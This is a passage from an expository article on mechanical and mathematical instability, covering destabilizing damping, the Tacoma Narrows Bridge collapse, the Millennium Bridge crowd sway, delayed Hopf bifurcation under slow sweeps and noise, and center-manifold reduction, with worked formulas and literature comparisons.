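Hans Ziegler, an engineer at ETH Zurich, came across this effect in 1952 in a simplified model of a flexible column. The model had two rigid rods of length l, one above the other, with a spring of stiffness c at each joint. A load P pressed on the top and always pointed along the upper rod, even when it tilted. In such a column, the tip mostly slants left as it moves right, and the reverse on the way back, so the load can do net work in every cycle.

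Without damping, Ziegler found that the column began to flutter at P = 2.086 c/l. With equal dampers of strength b at the two joints, the critical load was

P = 1.464 c/l + b²/(2ml³)

where m is the upper of the two masses in the model. As b shrinks to zero, the critical load approaches 1.464 c/l, about 30 percent below the undamped value. Identical dampers don't help here, because the two joints contribute differently to the column's two vibrations. Much stronger damping does help, since the last term then becomes large.

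According to Kirillov and Verhulst, Bottema gave the first complete explanation in 1956, but most researchers overlooked it for about fifty years. Engineers had already seen the same sensitivity in rotating machinery. In a 1933 analysis, a flexible shaft became unstable above a speed of ω(1 + δ/ν), where ω is the shaft's natural frequency, δ is the damping in the stationary parts and ν is the damping in the rotating parts. This limit is 2ω when the two are equal, but falls to 1.1ω when the stationary damping is a tenth as strong as the rotating damping.

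Later work has clarified when small damping is harmful. *The destabilizing effect of external damping* (2016) notes that researchers had attributed the effect only to damping inside the material, and shows that damping from the surroundings can also lower the flutter load of a column with a mass at its loaded end. It also finds that certain distributions of damping avoid the drop, as equal damping does in the worked example. *Non-holonomic constraints inducing flutter insability in structures under conservative loadings* (2020) studies a double pendulum with four sources of damping, whose flutter load jumps only when all four shrink to zero.

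### What twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge?

The original Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour (19 metres per second). Early that morning its deck moved up and down about 37 times a minute. Shortly after 10 o'clock the deck abruptly began to twist, with the two halves of the main span turning in opposite directions by up to 45 degrees. A 600-foot section fell at 11:02.

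Frederick Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor who was on the bridge that morning, timed the final twisting at 12 cycles per minute, or 0.2 per second. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) found that the familiar videos show 18 cycles per minute because technicians assumed the wrong camera speed when they converted the film.

The twisting was too slow to be forced resonance with the regular shedding of eddies. STRUCTURE magazine estimates the shedding frequency from a girder depth of 8 feet and a Strouhal number (shedding frequency times depth, divided by wind speed) of 0.11. In a wind of 42 miles per hour, this gives about 0.85 cycles per second, usually rounded to 1, which is more than four times the twisting frequency. Shedding remains a plausible cause of the earlier vertical motion, which had a frequency of about 0.6 cycles per second.

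Coupled flutter is harder to rule out, because the deck could both bend and twist. In 1948 the engineer Friedrich Bleich applied the theory of thin aircraft wings to the bridge. Scanlan calls this a clear misapplication, because air flows smoothly around a thin wing but separates from the edges of a deck with solid girders. The deck's H-shaped cross-section made a large vortex especially likely to form at its windward edge.

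More direct evidence comes from the wind-tunnel tests mentioned earlier, in which the damping changed sign at a critical wind speed. Louis Dunn of the California Institute of Technology made these measurements on a model of the deck that was twisting, not bending. The term b₂α′ in Scanlan's equation for M changes the damping in this way because it is a moment in step with the twisting velocity. The twist can therefore gain energy without bending, much as an iced line can gallop vertically without twisting.

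In *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the equivalent of the clamping test in a three-dimensional simulation of the bridge and the air around it. In an 18-metre-per-second wind, the simulated deck first moved vertically at 0.78 cycles per second and then twisted at 0.19. When they held the vertical displacement at zero, the twisting still grew exponentially, only slightly more slowly than before. When they prevented twisting, the vertical motion levelled off at a modest size. So the twisting didn't depend on coupling, though coupling may have strengthened it a little.

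In the simulation, the twist began to grow at a wind speed between 8 and 9 metres per second, about half the speed on the day of the collapse. The simulation leaves out structural damping, which would raise the threshold, and makes the air far more viscous than real air to keep the calculation manageable. Song and colleagues argue that the viscosity matters little because the flow always separates at the sharp edges of the girders. Their threshold agrees with several earlier experiments and calculations.

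### How vortices feed the twist

The quasi-steady assumption used for power lines doesn't work for this deck. It requires the wind to travel at least 20 to 30 deck widths during each twisting cycle, and on the day of the collapse the wind travelled only about eight. The forces depended on vortices created by the deck's motion and on how long those vortices took to cross the deck.

Green and Unruh describe a simple model of this process by the engineer Allan Larsen. As the windward edge rises through the level position, a vortex forms above it, and the vortex's low pressure pulls the edge upward, adding energy to the motion. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed. If it passes the middle just as the deck starts to turn back, it reaches the leeward side while that edge is rising, so its upward pull adds energy again. A slower vortex reaches the leeward side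 later and can remove energy instead.

In Larsen's model, gain and loss balance when a vortex takes one full period to cross. This gives a critical wind speed of

U = 4 f B

where f is the twisting frequency and B the width of the deck. With f = 0.2 and B = 12 metres, it is 9.6 metres per second. In the actual wind, a vortex would have crossed in about half a period, which is close to the favourable timing described above. The film gives some support for vortices of this kind. When the concrete began to break up, its dust showed a large vortex moving across the deck.

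The model works less well at high wind speeds. Green and Unruh show that it gives the wrong relation between wind speed and damping if the force of each vortex grows with the square of the wind speed, and they develop a more detailed model of how the vortices form and drift. In the simulation by Song and colleagues, the twisting moment was a quarter of a cycle out of phase with the angle of twist, which is the timing that supplies the most energy. The total work done by the moment closely matched the energy of the twisting.

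### Could the structure have caused the twisting?

The main rival account attributes the instability to the structure itself. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, modelled the deck and its cables without wind or damping. In their model, small vertical oscillations are stable, but oscillations above a certain amplitude periodically change the stiffness against twisting, so that a tiny twist can grow by taking energy from the vertical motion. They conclude that oscillations like those seen that morning, about 4 metres in amplitude, could have set off the twisting.

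This would explain why the change was so abrupt, which they think the aerodynamic theories don't explain convincingly. But the argument depends heavily on the amplitude of the vertical motion, which Green and Unruh put at only about 1.5 feet (half a metre) that morning. Also, the bridge's total energy can't increase in a model without wind, so the model can explain how the twisting began but not what sustained it for an hour.

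Song and colleagues added wind to the same structural equations. In their simulation, the vertical motion had only 0.85 megajoules of energy when the twisting began to grow rapidly, yet the twisting became dominant. Without wind, Arioli and Gazzola's threshold for the corresponding vertical motion is 82 megajoules. When Song and colleagues switched off the wind partway through, the twisting stopped growing. Large vertical motion was therefore not needed for twisting to take over in the simulation, though it could still have hastened the change on the real bridge.

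Recent experiments also support self-excited twisting. Hu, Zhao and Ge (2022), in *Wind-Induced Instability Mechanism of Old Tacoma Narrows Bridge from Aerodynamic Work Perspective*, forced an H-shaped section to twist through large angles and measured the work done by the air. The steady amplitude was the one at which this work equalled the energy lost to structural damping. They estimated that the bridge's damping ratio was about 0.0115 when it collapsed.

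*Experimental and Computational Analysis of Large-Amplitude Flutter in the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2025) reports tests of a deck section that twisted by up to 35 degrees. The part of the moment that follows the twisting velocity accounted for most of the change in damping as the amplitude changed. The kind of onset depended on the section's tilt to the wind. At a tilt of 9 degrees and a wind of 6.4 metres per second, small oscillations grew to a steady size. At 15 degrees and 5.6 metres per second, the damping changed sign at two amplitudes, so the section reached the large oscillation only if it was pushed hard enough.

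According to the same work, the trigger of the twisting is still debated, partly because the critical wind speeds from theory don't match those from experiments and from the bridge itself. Larsen attributed the difference to higher damping in the real bridge, while another group pointed to the angle of the wind. The abrupt change at 10 o'clock therefore has no agreed explanation, although there is strong evidence that the wind powered the twisting directly once it began. Larsen's simulations also suggest that designers could have prevented the twisting by using perforated girders instead of solid ones. In the simulations, this change stopped the large vortices from forming and raised the critical wind speed several times over.

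## How many walkers does it take to make a footbridge sway?

A crowd can make a bridge sway from side to side much as a wind can, with the number of walkers as the control parameter. The best-known case is London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge with spans of 81, 144 and 108 metres. It opened on 10 June 2000 and carried up to 2,000 people at a time that day. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge, describes large sideways movements that began when the bridge was crowded and died down when people left or stopped walking. The centre span moved by up to about 70 millimetres, and the bridge closed two days later.

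People usually take about two steps a second. The left and right feet push the deck sideways in opposite directions, so the sideways force repeats about once a second. This force is roughly a tenth as strong as the vertical force, and bridge designers had assumed that the sideways pushes of people stepping at random times would largely cancel.

### Counting walkers as negative damping

Arup's tests on the closed bridge showed that the average sideways force from each walker was roughly proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck:

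F = k V

This is negative damping, so each walker cancels a little of the bridge's own damping. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) derives a critical number of people from this effect.

In its simplest sideways vibration, a span moves most at the middle and not at all at its ends, in the shape of half a sine wave. If the middle moves at velocity V, the deck under a walker a fraction s of the way along moves at V sin(πs). The walker pushes with a force k V sin(πs), and the power supplied is this force times the local velocity, or k V² sin²(πs). The average of sin² over the span is one half, so N evenly spread walkers supply

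power gained = ½ N k V²

The span's own damping removes

power lost = 4π ζ f M V²

where ζ is the damping ratio, f the frequency in cycles per second and M the modal mass, which is the mass that would have the same kinetic energy as the span if all of it moved as fast as the middle. Gain and loss are equal when

N = 8π ζ f M / k

The velocity cancels, so the critical number doesn't depend on how far the deck is already swaying. Low and Burnton give a more general formula, for walkers who are not evenly spread, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, and trace it to the 2001 paper, which Low co-wrote. If everyone gathers at the middle of the span, the critical number is half as large.

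For the north span, the modal mass was 113,000 kilograms, the frequency 1.03 cycles per second and the damping ratio 0.0075. Low and Burnton propose a k of 300 newton-seconds per metre, based on the tests. The formula then gives

N = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73

Each walker removes the same amount of damping. With 36 people on the span, about half the damping is left, and nobody is likely to notice the difference. With 80, the damping is slightly negative and a small sway doubles in about two and a half minutes. With 100, it doubles in about 40 seconds. The engineers writing in Ingenia warn that a bridge's behaviour below the critical number of walkers therefore does not predict its behaviour above it.

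### The crowd test on the north span

Arup also measured the threshold directly, before adding any dampers to the north span. Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes how people walked back and forth along the span at a pace matched to its lowest sideways frequency, while the organisers increased their number in steps. The deck's acceleration rose only slightly until 166 people were walking on the span, which can hold perhaps 700. The sway then grew so violently that the organisers stopped the test. The acceleration peaked at about 0.08 g, which corresponds to a movement of about 20 millimetres to either side.

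Other bridges show a similar pattern. On the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, roughly doubling the crowd to 145 people raised the peak acceleration sixfold.

The observed 166 is more than twice the calculated 73. To get 166 from the formula, k would have to be about 132 instead of 300. Some of the difference may come from using a single value of k for every bridge. Low and Burnton propose 300 for all sideways frequencies up to 1.3 cycles per second, although the tests covered only 0.48 to 1.03. A high value is cautious for design, but it may not be the best estimate for this span.

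Adding people in steps can also make the threshold look too high, because the sway grows very slowly just past the critical number and more people arrive in the meantime. This delay probably explains only part of the gap, because if k were 300, a sway of one millimetre with 120 people on the span would reach 20 millimetres in under two minutes.

Low and Burnton also report that the instability did not always start as soon as the number of walkers exceeded the calculated limit. Walkers seemed to keep stepping at random until something, possibly the wind, moved the deck enough for them to respond. If so, F = kV overstates the force at very small sways, and a still deck can remain stable until something pushes it, much like an oscillator held by dry friction. Low and Burnton advise designers to assume that such a push will come.

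The test can't show whether the onset was soft or hard, because it ended before the sway reached a steady size and included no measurements with a shrinking crowd. On opening day, the movement stopped growing when people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades.

### Why models give different numbers

Several models are attempts to derive the critical number from the way people walk. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) gives each walker a natural pace, which the swaying deck can speed up or slow down. Walkers whose natural pace is close to the bridge's frequency fall into step with it and push roughly in time with its velocity. The others drift in and out of step, and in this model they do no net work. A larger sway brings more walkers into step, and together they push the deck harder. The spread of natural paces works against this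 feedback, so the deck stays still until the crowd is large enough.

For the north span, this model gives a critical number of 148 walkers. Nobody had measured how strongly a moving deck changes a person's pace, so Strogatz and colleagues estimated that sensitivity by fitting the model to the crowd test, then adjusted the estimate slightly because the test added people in steps. The critical number is therefore not an independent prediction.

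Abdulrehem and Ott (2008), in *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge*, reduced a closely related model to a few equations. They assumed that each walker pushes with a peak force of 25 newtons and responds to the deck with a sensitivity of 1.75 seconds per metre, and that natural paces have a relative spread of 0.072. Their critical number of walkers is 73, the same as Dallard and colleagues' formula gives with k = 300.

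The agreement has a simple explanation. At the threshold, the synchronization model acts like a crowd that obeys F = kV, with

k = (peak force × sensitivity) / (2 × relative spread)

The assumed values give k = 304. The close match is partly luck, however, because the sensitivity is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The critical number in this expression depends strongly on the assumptions about how people walk. Halving the spread of paces halves it, and a crowd of identical walkers has no threshold. Abdulrehem and Ott's figure of 73 assumes that the average pace matches the bridge's natural frequency exactly. If people walk about 8 percent more slowly, the critical number rises to about 143.

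The onset in the model is soft but steep. With N walkers, the steady sway is proportional to N√(1 − 73/N), and is about 3 millimetres with 74 walkers and 18 millimetres with 100.

Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2017), in *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge*, modelled the forces of walking in more detail. In one version, each walker is an upside-down pendulum that rocks from foot to foot. In another, each walker is an oscillator similar to van der Pol's. When the walkers have different paces, the pendulum model has a threshold of about 160 walkers. Unlike the simpler models, these models have a threshold even when all the walkers are identical.

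The close match to the observed number again results from tuning. In the van der Pol version, the researchers chose the walkers' natural frequency so that the walkers would lock to the bridge when their number reached 165. When the researchers changed the bridge's frequency, they retuned the walkers and obtained 165 again.

| Model | Critical number | Source of the least certain value |
|---|---|---|
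| Force proportional to velocity (Dallard and colleagues) | 73 | General design value of k from tests on the bridge |
| Falling into step (Strogatz and colleagues) | 148 | Sensitivity fitted to the crowd test |
| Falling into step, reduced equations (Abdulrehem and Ott) | 73 | Rough estimate of sensitivity |
| Foot forces (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh) | About 160 to 165 | Walking parameters chosen to match the test |

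The bridge's own damping is another source of error, since the critical number is proportional to it. The 2021 simulations discussed below use a damping ratio of about 0.02 for a bridge with the same modal mass. Changing only the damping ratio to that value in Dallard and colleagues' formula would raise the critical number from 73 to about 195.

### Falling into step or keeping balance?

People can also supply energy to the deck without changing their pace. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two walkers who are mirror images. One has just put down a left foot and the other a right foot, so their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck then moves left, it carries both feet with it. The right leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the left leg leans further and pushes more. The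 net push is now to the left, in the direction of the deck's motion. Where the walkers step next to keep their balance can strengthen or reverse this effect.

Falling into step and adjusting foot placement to keep one's balance can therefore each produce a critical number of walkers. Belykh and colleagues compared three simulated crowds: one that could not synchronize with the bridge, one that could synchronize weakly and one with a strong tendency to synchronize. In all three, large sways began once the walkers had reduced the total damping to zero, and any marked synchrony came afterward. They conclude that synchrony is usually a consequence of the instability rather than its cause, though it can later strengthen or limit the sway. One uncertainty in their account is how walkers judge their balance. In one simulation, a walker who judged it relative to the ground added energy to the deck,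 while one who judged it relative to the deck removed energy. Limited evidence from laboratory experiments gives some support to the first rule.

A model that gives the right critical number doesn't show why the bridge swayed, because each kind of model contains at least one poorly known quantity that researchers can adjust until the threshold is near 166. The measured law F = kV, in which force is proportional to velocity, doesn't identify the mechanism either. Strogatz and colleagues showed that a synchronizing crowd obeys it approximately, because the degree of synchrony grows almost in proportion to the sway. Belykh and colleagues obtain a force proportional to velocity from walkers who keep their own pace. In other systems too, different mechanisms can lead to the same equations, which limits what one can infer about the mechanism from the equations alone.

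The two explanations differ more clearly on the effect of people who are out of step. In the synchronization model, these people add nothing to the sway on average, so a bridge whose frequency is far from any normal walking pace should be safe. But when a festival crowd crossed the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, it excited two sideways vibrations at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 cycles per second, and neither matched the average pace. Belykh and colleagues reviewed reports on about 30 bridges and found little direct evidence of synchronized footsteps. On the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, video analysis suggested that at most 20 percent of the crowd walked in step with the deck.

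This favours the balance explanation as the more general one, although many of the reports are anecdotal and few investigators recorded people's feet. Videos of the Millennium Bridge show heads and upper bodies moving together, which would also happen if people were trying to keep their balance. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still uses the older explanation, attributing the sway to walkers locking into step with the bridge.

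The explanation matters for design. Balance corrections could make a bridge that sways at 0.4 cycles per second unstable, even though walkers would have to slow to less than half their usual pace to match it. A designer who assumed that walkers had to match the sway might consider that bridge safe. Adding damping raises the critical number under either explanation, and Arup chose this solution for the Millennium Bridge, fitting 37 viscous dampers and more than 50 tuned mass dampers (weights on springs that absorb vibration). The aim was a sideways damping ratio of 0.15 to 0.20. Even at 0.15, Dallard and colleagues' formula gives a critical number of about 1,460 for the north span, twice as many people as it can hold. On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people walked across the bridge three times at different speeds. Newland reports that the accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed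 limits.

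## How long after the critical value is crossed does the oscillation appear?

On a footbridge that slowly fills with people, the sway may become noticeable only after the crowd has passed its critical size. In a system without noise, a slower increase often does not remove this lag. The control parameter can pass the critical value by the same large amount before any oscillation appears, however slowly it rises. Mathematicians call this delayed loss of stability. It matters when testing a system by gradually raising a parameter and watching for oscillation.

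### Growth has to undo the earlier decay

The simplest example includes only linear decay and growth:

z′ = (m + iω) z

Here z is a complex number. Its absolute value, |z|, is the size of a disturbance, and its angle gives the phase. The growth rate m rises steadily as m = εt, starting from a negative value, −a. The constant ε is the sweep rate. Rotation at the frequency ω has no effect on the size, which is

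|z| = |z₀| exp((m² − a²) / (2ε))

where z₀ is the starting value. Since m appears only as a square, the disturbance has the same size at m and at −m. It shrinks until m = 0 and regains its starting size exactly at m = +a. The sweep rate determines how small the disturbance becomes in between, but not where it recovers. If the sweep is ten times slower, the disturbance decays for ten times as long and then takes ten times as long to grow back.

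With a = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the disturbance decays for 500 units of time. At the critical value, it is e⁻¹²⁵, or about 10⁻⁵⁴, of its original size. The state of rest then becomes unstable, but the disturbance has to grow from this tiny size. Even at m = 0.4, where disturbances grow by half in every unit of time, it is still only 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of its original size.

The hypothetical mast from earlier, with a critical wind speed of 10 metres per second, shows the same effect. Suppose a perfectly smooth wind rises by 1 metre per second every hour. A sway of 10 centimetres at 9 metres per second shrinks to about a third of a millimetre at 10, and does not return to 10 centimetres until the wind reaches 11.

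Under the entry-exit rule, the disturbance regains its starting size when the total growth since the crossing equals the total decay before it, even if the growth rate is not proportional to the parameter. On a graph of growth rate against the parameter p, a steady sweep reaches this point when the area above zero after the crossing equals the area below zero before it. If the growth rate is p + p², for example, it rises more steeply after the crossing than before. A sweep that starts at p = −0.5 then ends its quiet phase at p = 0.37, instead of at 0.5 as it would if the growth rate were proportional to p.

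Time spent waiting before the sweep also affects the delay, as Cantisán, Yanchuk and colleagues (2023) show in *Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping*. If the example system first sits at m = −0.5 for 100 units of time, its disturbance shrinks by a further factor of e⁵⁰ and returns to its starting size at m = 0.59 instead of 0.5. A system that has been calm for longer can therefore stay calm further into the unstable range.

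The delay also makes a soft onset look like a hard one. In the soft system r′ = m r − r³, if a slow sweep begins at m = −0.5 with an amplitude of 0.01, the amplitude shrinks at first and returns to 0.01 only at m = 0.5, where the stable oscillation has an amplitude of 0.71. The amplitude then grows most of the way to 0.71 in about 10 units of time, while m rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. If the sweep then reverses, the oscillation shrinks smoothly and dies out near m = 0. The difference between the two directions resembles hysteresis, but holding m fixed at 0.3 shows that it is not true hysteresis, because even a tiny disturbance eventually grows there.

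### Why there is a maximal delay

The equation above has an unusual feature: its state of rest is z = 0 for every value of m. In most systems the resting position shifts with the parameter, as a mast leans further in a stronger wind. M. A. Shishkova, of Lev Pontryagin's school in the Soviet Union, published the first analysis of a delay with a shifting state of rest in 1973. Goh, Kaper and Vo (2020), in *Delayed Hopf bifurcation and space-time buffer curves in the Complex Ginzburg-Landau equation*, write out a version of Shishkova's equation. Without its cubic term, and with a constant h, it becomes

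z′ = (m + iω) z + εh

The extra term is a weak, constant push. It might seem that such a push would keep renewing the disturbance and so prevent any long delay. But a steady force does no net work on a vibration over a full cycle, and here too the effects of the push almost cancel as z rotates. They don't cancel perfectly, because m changes a little during each cycle. Adding them up over the whole sweep leaves a disturbance that, well past the crossing, has the size

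|z| ≈ h √(2πε) exp((m² − ω²) / (2ε))

This has the same form as the earlier solution, with ω in place of a, so the leftover disturbance becomes large near m = ω regardless of when the sweep began. The system leaves rest near m = a or m = ω, whichever comes first. With ω = 1, it leaves rest near 0.5 if the sweep starts at −0.5, but near 1 if the sweep starts at −2 or −20. The value m = ω is called the buffer point, and its distance from the critical value is the maximal delay.

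The cancellation depends on rotation. If ω is zero, the push always acts in the same direction, and the system leaves the resting state soon after the crossing. This is why Berglund contrasts the Hopf bifurcation with the pitchfork bifurcation, in which a real eigenvalue passes through zero and two new resting states appear. At a pitchfork, the delay generally disappears if the original resting state moves with the parameter, but it can be very long, even without rotation, if the resting states stay fixed. In *Enhanced Delay to Bifurcation*, Françoise, Piquet and Vidal (2007) constructed a system that repeatedly passes between two such states and stays near them for longer and longer after they become unstable.

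A lightly damped structure usually comes nowhere near the buffer point, where the growth rate equals the angular frequency and a disturbance grows about 535-fold in every cycle. The mast would need a wind of roughly 2,000 metres per second to reach that point. Its starting conditions, or gusts, would end the delay at a much lower wind speed.

### From one example to a general theorem

Anatoly Neishtadt announced a general result in 1985 and published proofs in 1987 and 1988. He showed that if the equations are analytic, meaning that they equal their own power series near every point, a slow passage through a Hopf bifurcation must produce a delay. When the oscillation appears, the parameter is past the critical value by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the sweep slows. In 1989 Baer, Erneux and Rinzel studied the memory effect, in which the point where the oscillation appears depends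 on where the sweep began.

The proofs treat time as a complex number, which in the example means allowing complex values of m. The eigenvalue m + iω is then zero at m = −iω. Two straight lines, called Stokes lines, run from that point and meet the real axis at −ω and ω, the two thresholds from the previous calculation. The accumulated growth is constant along these lines. Disturbances that settle near the resting state before −ω all depart near ω.

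*On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations* (Neishtadt, June 2026) extended this result to a much broader class of systems. Shishkova's example is exceptional because its resting position remains a well-behaved function of complex time even where the eigenvalue is zero. Typically, two complex resting states merge there, much as two real ones do at a fold bifurcation. Neishtadt proved that the Stokes lines from that point still give the maximal delay, with an error of order ε|ln ε|. For ε = 0.001, ε|ln ε| is about 0.007. The system can stay near its resting state longer than this maximum only if its starting conditions are specially chosen.

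The new theorem covers systems in which an eigenvalue reaches zero at a complex time. The other typical possibility is that two eigenvalues become equal. A mass on a spring of fixed stiffness is in the second group because its eigenvalues can't be zero while the stiffness is positive. The older theorem still guarantees a delay for it if the equations are analytic.

Neishtadt notes that the delay also occurs when a repeating motion loses stability and in processes that advance in steps. Applications range from lasers to epidemics, and researchers have measured the delay in a neural network. Goh and colleagues cite a climate model in which the delay might explain why glacial cycles lengthened from 40,000 to about 100,000 years.

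Their own work concerns oscillations spread out in space, where the delay can vary from place to place. In one simulation, with ω = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the constant push was strongest in the middle of the region. Large oscillations began there at about m = 0.5 and started later farther from the middle. During a sweep, one part of a system can therefore be oscillating while another is still quiet.

### Why smooth equations may show no delay

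A function can have derivatives of every order without being analytic. The standard example is zero when p is zero or negative and e^(−1/p) when p is positive. It rises so gently from p = 0 that all its derivatives there are zero. Its power series around that point is therefore zero for every p, even though the function is positive when p is positive.

If the push in the example follows this function of m instead of being constant, its effects cancel less completely. With ω = 1, the constant push leaves a disturbance proportional to √(2πε) e^(−1/(2ε)). The new push leaves a disturbance of roughly e^(−√(2/ε)), which is still tiny but far larger. At ε = 0.001, a system swept from m = −2 departs near m = 0.3 instead of m = 1. At ε = 0.000001, it departs near m = 0.05.

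"No delay" means that the delay, measured in the parameter, tends to zero as the sweep slows, so the oscillation need not appear exactly at the critical value. Kuehn (2018), in *Uncertainty Transformation via Hopf Bifurcation in Fast-Slow Systems*, summarizes Neishtadt's results as showing a long delay in analytic systems and typically a short one in systems that are only smooth. It would be hard to tell from measurements whether a real machine obeys analytic equations, but noise usually ends the delay before the difference matters.

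### How noise shortens the delay

The effect of a weak vibration at the oscillator's own frequency does not cancel over a cycle. In the example with ε = 0.001, a push of strength 10⁻⁶ at frequency ω is enough to make the departure happen earlier, at m = 0.14. Random noise has a similar effect because it contains a little of every frequency.

Suppose random kicks would, on their own, move the system by about 10⁻⁶ in one unit of time. The original disturbance shrinks below this level long before the crossing. From then on, the noise keeps supplying new disturbances of about its own size, and the system loses all trace of where it started. After the crossing, a disturbance has to grow only a millionfold, instead of by a factor of 10⁵⁴. If σ is the strength of the noise, departure comes near

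m = √(2ε |ln σ|)

which is 0.17 for these values, instead of 0.5.

Lythe (1994), in *A noise-controlled dynamic bifurcation*, derived a more accurate formula for the equation without rotation. It accounts for the kicks that accumulate near the critical value, where damping is too weak to remove them quickly. With this formula, the most probable departure is at 0.154, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Rotation changes the departure point very little.

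The table applies this formula to sweeps that start at m = −0.5 with a disturbance of size 1. Departure means the disturbance has returned to size 1.

| Sweep rate ε | Departure without noise | Departure with noise of 10⁻⁶ | Time from crossing to departure, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 154 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 470 |
| 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 1,460 |

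In the fastest sweep, the original disturbance is still about as large as the noise when m reaches zero, so noise makes little difference. In the slower sweeps, noise determines when the oscillation appears. With a slower sweep, the oscillation appears at a value of m closer to the critical value, but after a longer wait.

Weakening the noise has little effect, because the delay depends only on the logarithm of the noise strength. At ε = 0.001, making the noise a thousand times weaker moves the departure from 0.154 to 0.193. To restore the full delay, the noise would have to be below about 10⁻⁵⁵, which no laboratory could achieve.

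Rounding errors can shorten the delay even in a computer simulation. Standard arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so if the resting position is a number such as 1, errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ keep disturbing the system. Treated as noise, they would end the delay near m = 0.26. Cantisán and colleagues found this kind of limit in simulations of several standard systems, including a nerve-cell model with a soft Hopf bifurcation. Starting the sweep further from the critical value lengthened the delay, but only up to a certain distance. Beyond that distance, the delay for slow sweeps was proportional to the square root of the sweep rate, as it roughly is in the table.

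The delay depends more on the kind of noise than on its exact strength. Lythe also considered noise proportional to the disturbance, which arises when the growth rate fluctuates. This noise shrinks with the disturbance, so it can't dominate near the crossing, and when weak it leaves the delay almost unchanged. Gusts that only vary the mast's damping would therefore not end the delay early, unlike gusts that push it sideways.

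### What a quiet sweep can show

A system may still be quiet after a slowly rising parameter has passed its critical value. Without noise, raising the parameter more slowly does not prevent this delay. Cantisán and colleagues use the term "borrowed time" for the period when the old state has lost stability but the system still follows it. Lowering the parameter early enough in this period can prevent the change.

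To keep the disturbance small, the sweep has to reverse well before the expected departure, because the disturbance keeps growing until m returns to zero. If the sweep reverses at the same speed, the disturbance grows by the same factor on the way back to zero as it did on the way out. In the example without noise, the disturbance stays below its starting size only if the sweep reverses before m = 0.35, although without a reversal the system would appear calm until m = 0.5. With noise of 10⁻⁶, the limit is about m = 0.11.

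Noise gives more reason to trust a sweep that shows no oscillation, because it limits how far the parameter can pass the critical value before the oscillation becomes detectable. If an engineer knows that the noise strength is at least 10⁻⁶, and a gauge that can detect an amplitude of 0.01 shows nothing during a sweep at ε = 0.001, then m is probably not much above 0.12. At a tenth of that sweep rate, the limit falls to about 0.04. This inference requires an estimate of the noise that acts directly on the system, and the parameter may still be slightly past the critical value.

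The engineer can get a more direct answer by holding the parameter fixed and giving the system a small push, as in an ordinary stability test. Above the critical value, however, the push also ends the delay and starts the oscillation, so the engineer needs to be able to lower the parameter quickly.

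## Why do such different systems follow the same equations?

A swaying mast, a vacuum-tube circuit and a population of prey animals have little in common physically, yet near its critical value each follows the same polar form with one cubic term. Most real systems need far more than two numbers to describe their state, but this short equation is enough because one mathematical step reduces the number of variables and another reduces the number of nonlinear terms.

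### Fast variables follow slow ones

Near the critical value, a few disturbances grow or decay very slowly, while all the others die out quickly. The fast variables soon lose all trace of their starting values and follow the slow ones. A system with one variable of each kind shows how this works:

x′ = m x + x y

y′ = −y − x²

The state of rest has the eigenvalues m and −1. When m is 0.01, a small disturbance in x takes about 100 units of time to grow by a factor of e, whereas y settles within a few units. While y settles, x hardly changes, so y ends up close to −x². Putting this value into the equation for x gives

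x′ = m x − x³

This equation has stable resting states at x = ±√m, or ±0.1 when m is 0.01.

Although y decays, it can't be ignored, because setting it to zero leaves x′ = m x, in which growth never stops. If the second equation contained +x² instead of −x², the reduced equation would be x′ = m x + x³, and the onset would be a jump. A quickly decaying variable can therefore determine the kind of onset, even though it does not affect the critical value.

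The curve that y follows is a center manifold, a curve or surface through the equilibrium that lines up with the critical directions there. A motion that starts on it stays on it while near the equilibrium. Its dimension equals the number of critical eigenvalues, which is one in this example and two for a Hopf bifurcation. According to a general result called the reduction principle, given in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Centre manifold*, the full system near the equilibrium behaves like its motion on the center manifold, combined with simple exponential decay or growth in the other directions. Mathematicians include the control parameter as an extra variable that never changes. They have also proved that center manifolds exist for certain equations with delays and for some that describe continuous media, where the state consists of infinitely many numbers.

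The reduction is reliable only close to the equilibrium. At m = 0, a more accurate formula for the curve is y = −x² − 2x⁴. The second term is 2 percent of the first at x = 0.1 and 50 percent at x = 0.5.

### Removing terms by changing variables

For a Hopf bifurcation, the equations on the center manifold still have two variables and may contain many nonlinear terms. A suitable change of variables removes most of them. Suppose the two variables are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number z, and that at the critical value

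z′ = iz + b z²

A new variable w, defined by z = w + c w², is almost equal to z for small disturbances. Substituting it and keeping terms up to second order gives

w′ = iw + (b − ic) w²

With c = −ib, the quadratic term disappears. The distortion it caused is now part of the relation between z and w.

The same method fails for the cubic term in

z′ = iz + b|z|²z

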